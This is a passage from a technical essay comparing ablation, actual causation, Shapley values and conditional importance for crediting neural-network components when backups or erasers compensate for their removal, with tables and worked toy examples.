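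Under **counterfactual dependence**, P contributes 0 because removing it switches on B and the output stays at 1. B also contributes 0 because removing it changes nothing. In a case of preemption, simple ablation finds the primary cause only if the backup replaces it incompletely, although Mueller writes that ablation would find it and miss only the backup.

Definitions of **actual causation** identify what brought about a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a version in which other variables may be frozen at their actual values. With B frozen at its actual value of 0, removing P lowers the output to 0, so P is a cause. Removing B has no effect whether or not P is frozen, so B is not a cause.

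The **Shapley value**, from cooperative game theory, averages what a component adds over all possible orders of adding the components one at a time. Whichever of P and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

A component's **conditional importance** is the effect of removing it after a specified failure. If P is already gone, removing B lowers the output from 1 to 0, so B's conditional importance is 1. Likewise, P's conditional importance is 1 if B is already gone.

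The next table compares this example with an overdetermined one, in which P and B are both active from the start.

| Definition | P, preemption | B, preemption | P, overdetermination | B, overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual causation | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Conditional importance, other component removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

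Only actual causation separates preemption from overdetermination. The other definitions use just the output when components are removed, and in both cases that output is 0 if both components are gone and 1 otherwise. Actual causation also uses B's value in the intact run, which is 0 under preemption and 1 under overdetermination. In the second case, removing P with B frozen at 1 has no effect, so P alone isn't a cause. Removing both components changes the output, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

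Denoising can also separate the two cases. Inserting an overdetermining component's clean value of 1 restores the output, while inserting a fully inactive backup's clean value of 0 does nothing. Running both noising and denoising therefore finds the inputs of an OR gate but still misses a fully inactive backup. Mueller suggests injecting a high activation into an inactive component, which would find the backup but could activate a pathway the model never uses.

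### Actual causation and freezing

Lewis's solution to preemption was to count C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them. In the example, P's addition to the final residual stream depends on P, and the output depends on that addition because B has stayed inactive. P therefore counts as a cause of the output.

Another problem is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of events. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects most dependences in neural networks not to carry through chains, because information can travel by so many routes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*,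 Lewis later revised his theory fairly radically in response to doubts about preemption.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition lets the analyst set other variables to values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the analyst supposes that Billy didn't throw. But supposing that Suzy didn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, so the definition needed further restrictions, along with extra variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Halpern's 2015 version lets the analyst freeze variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the analyst holds that fixed, and without Suzy's throw the bottle doesn't break.

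Under this version, X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

1. X had the value x, and the event happened.
2. There is some set W of other variables such that, with W frozen at its actual values, changing X would have prevented the event.
3. If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

Path patching performs the intervention in the second condition. It changes the sender and freezes later heads at their clean-run values, so W is the set of later heads. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect using the same operation with the largest possible W, resetting every other variable to its actual value.

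In path patching, the experimenter chooses W, the set of components to hold fixed, before running the experiment, while Halpern's definition requires only that the dependence appear for some choice of W. W can be empty, so a component is an actual cause whenever ordinary ablation would prevent the event. A duplicate-token head has almost no direct effect on the answer, but it could still be an actual cause on a sentence where ablating it changes the answer.

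Searching through every possible set W of variables to freeze is impractical in a large network. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's definition but specifies which variables can be causes and which may be frozen. An interpretability researcher could similarly limit W to the heads that respond to an ablation.

The definition works well for backups but badly for erasure. Suppose a component writes 2 and a later one subtracts whatever the first wrote, so the output is 0. If we freeze the subtraction at −2, removing the first component changes the output to −2. Under the definition, the first component is therefore an actual cause of the 0 output, even though the output would also have been 0 without it.

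Halpern notes that researchers have handled many counterexamples to the earlier definitions by considering which situations are normal. That doesn't obviously help here. In an ordinary run, a component never subtracts 2 when there is nothing to subtract. But P counts as a cause only because of the situation where P is missing and B stays inactive, which never happens in an ordinary run either.

Actual causation is also yes-or-no, so a researcher has to choose an event, such as the model preferring "Mary" to "John". Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that a definition is useful. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues for a general constraint on such definitions and finds that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it.

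### What each definition is useful for

Compensation is usually partial, so the four definitions give fractional values. The next table applies them to the partial backup and partial erasure cases from the earlier toy model, where P writes 2 and ablating it lowers the output by only 0.6. For actual causation, the table shows the size of the change when the other component is frozen.

| Measure | P, with a backup | The backup | P, with erasure | The eraser |
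|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Ablation with the other component frozen | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.4 |
| Shapley value | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Ablation with the other component removed | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |

P has the same score in both cases under all four definitions, so a researcher also has to measure the other component to find out whether P is backed up or erased.

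Ordinary ablation is the right measure for predicting the effect of a deletion. Someone who wants to prune P from the model needs to know that the loss will be 0.6. But the prediction covers only that deletion. In the original example, P and B each score 0, yet deleting both would remove the entire output. A score of 0 also doesn't show that a component has no role, because other causes may be enough to produce the behavior (*Representation in large language models*, 2025).

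Freezing the backup is better for explaining a particular run. On this prompt, P wrote the whole 2 and the backup wrote nothing. With erasure, freezing also gives 2, although only 0.6 of that reached the output.

The Shapley value divides credit into two shares that always add up to the full output, which is 1.3 + 0.7 = 2 with the backup and 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 with the eraser. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and estimated the values from samples because exact values would take too much computation. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy. The Shapley value suits a search for important components because redundant ones keep some credit, whereas single ablations would score them near zero.

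A drawback is that credit depends on components that do nothing in the run. If P has k backups and any one of them is enough, each of the k + 1 components gets 1/(k + 1). P's share is therefore ½ with one backup and 1/9 with eight, though P does the same thing in both cases.

Conditional importance helps with planning for failure, for example when someone wants to disable a behavior and needs to know which components could restore it. Its main weakness is that the analyst has to specify the failure, and different failures can expose different backups. It also can't show which component was active in the intact run, since P and B both score 1 in the original example.

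Removing a backup after the failure also differs from freezing it, unless the backup was completely inactive before the failure. Removal takes away everything the backup does, while freezing takes away only its response to the failure.

### Why one interaction number cannot separate redundancy from synergy

A researcher could keep one contribution score per component and add a number for each pair to show whether the two components are redundant (either is enough) or synergistic (both are needed). The sign of this number depends on whether the experiment adds or removes components. With an OR gate, adding both inputs has less effect than the sum of adding each alone, while removing both has more effect than the sum of removing each alone. The reverse holds for an AND gate.

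A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects doesn't establish overdetermination, because ablating the inputs of an AND gate, or the steps of a chain, produces the same pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features in groups of three in a model trained on cell biology and found this pattern in 94.1% of 5,000 cases. The paper interprets it as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that require several features at once, but such gates could also have produced the result.

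A pair can also be redundant and synergistic at once. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) added words to "this movie is" and measured how positive a language model rated the sentence. "Horribly" and "bad" were redundant. "Not" and "bad" were synergistic because together they form a negation. They were also partly redundant because the model treats each word as negative by itself.

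Aghilar and colleagues therefore give each pair two numbers. For components i and j and a set C of other components that are present, let v be the model's performance. The interaction is

Δ(C) = v(C, i, j) − v(C, i) − v(C, j) + v(C)

The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ over all sets C, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative Δ.

Suppose an output is 1 when at least two of three components are present, and 0 otherwise. If the third is absent, the other two are both needed, and Δ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third is present, either of the other two is enough, and Δ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The pair's synergy and redundancy are both 1. A standard Shapley interaction index averages the two values of Δ and gives 0, the same as for two components that never interact.

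In the parity example behind Aghilar and colleagues' proof, some indices score every pair as 0, and the others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of ¼ or −¼. Neither result shows that the effect belongs to all three inputs together. They say that this is an exact failure in one kind of system and doesn't prove that a single number always fails. On their ten IOI heads, pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so a single signed number would have mixed the two.

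They also give each component a separate profile, based on how much it improves performance when added to different sets of the others:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest improvement over all sets.
- **Redundancy** is the improvement when the component is alone, minus the smallest improvement.
- **Synergy** is the largest improvement minus the improvement when the component is alone.

This profile can miss redundancy. In the two-out-of-three example, a component adds 0 when alone, 1 when one other is present and 0 when both others are. Its synergy is 1 and its redundancy is 0, even though the intact system would work without it. The two numbers per pair don't have this problem. Neither method can distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because both use only the results of removing components.

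A single number can still work in simple cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted words in sentences so that a classifier's decision depended on one word, on either of two, or on two together. A pairwise Shapley interaction index identified these types of dependence with an F1 score of 0.901. The index would probably do worse on pairs whose relation changes with context, as in the two-out-of-three example.

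### Whether a component has a single contribution

Rushing and Nanda doubt that a "true effect" is well defined when a component has a high direct effect and later components compensate perfectly for its removal. Such a component could be irrelevant, or important but compensated for. In the example with P and B, however, a researcher can calculate all four scores from the result of each removal and each component's value in the intact run. The doubt is only about which score to call the "contribution", and that depends on what the researcher wants to know.

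McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after an ablation, and suggest that actual causation may help. When the circuit is a true backup, actual causation clearly identifies the layer that acted as the cause. But much of the compensation they found in late layers came from MLPs that stopped erasing, and actual causation gives its least plausible results in such cases.

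Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend that researchers report interactions instead of trying to remove them from their estimates. The only methods guaranteed to remove them would search through combinations of components, which is impractical in large models. Researchers can use the reported interactions to learn how much a component's effect depends on the prompt or how much two mechanisms overlap.

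They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which argues that epidemiologists too often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance. One of its examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The group of males produces the female, but she has offspring only by mating with a male. The whole effect of the group on offspring is therefore mediated interaction, and an analysis that left out the interaction would miss the biological mechanism.

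Another example contrasts two kinds of damage. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and in the example's simplified account, the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is an interaction. Radiation permanently damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect is a pure indirect effect.

These examples are good reasons to report interactions, but in all of them the interaction is positive, because the mediator works only together with the exposure. They resemble S-inhibition heads more than backups, which tend to produce negative interactions. Reporting a negative interaction is a first step toward finding a backup, but it doesn't identify one by itself.

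Gong and colleagues go further, arguing that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe how causal responsibility shifts when the circuit found in the intact state is disrupted, not just identify that circuit. This requirement is reasonable when researchers plan to test the circuit by ablation, or to prune or edit the model. It is too strong for an explanation of one ordinary run. P produced the output on that run whether or not B was ready to replace it, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle whether or not Billy had thrown one.
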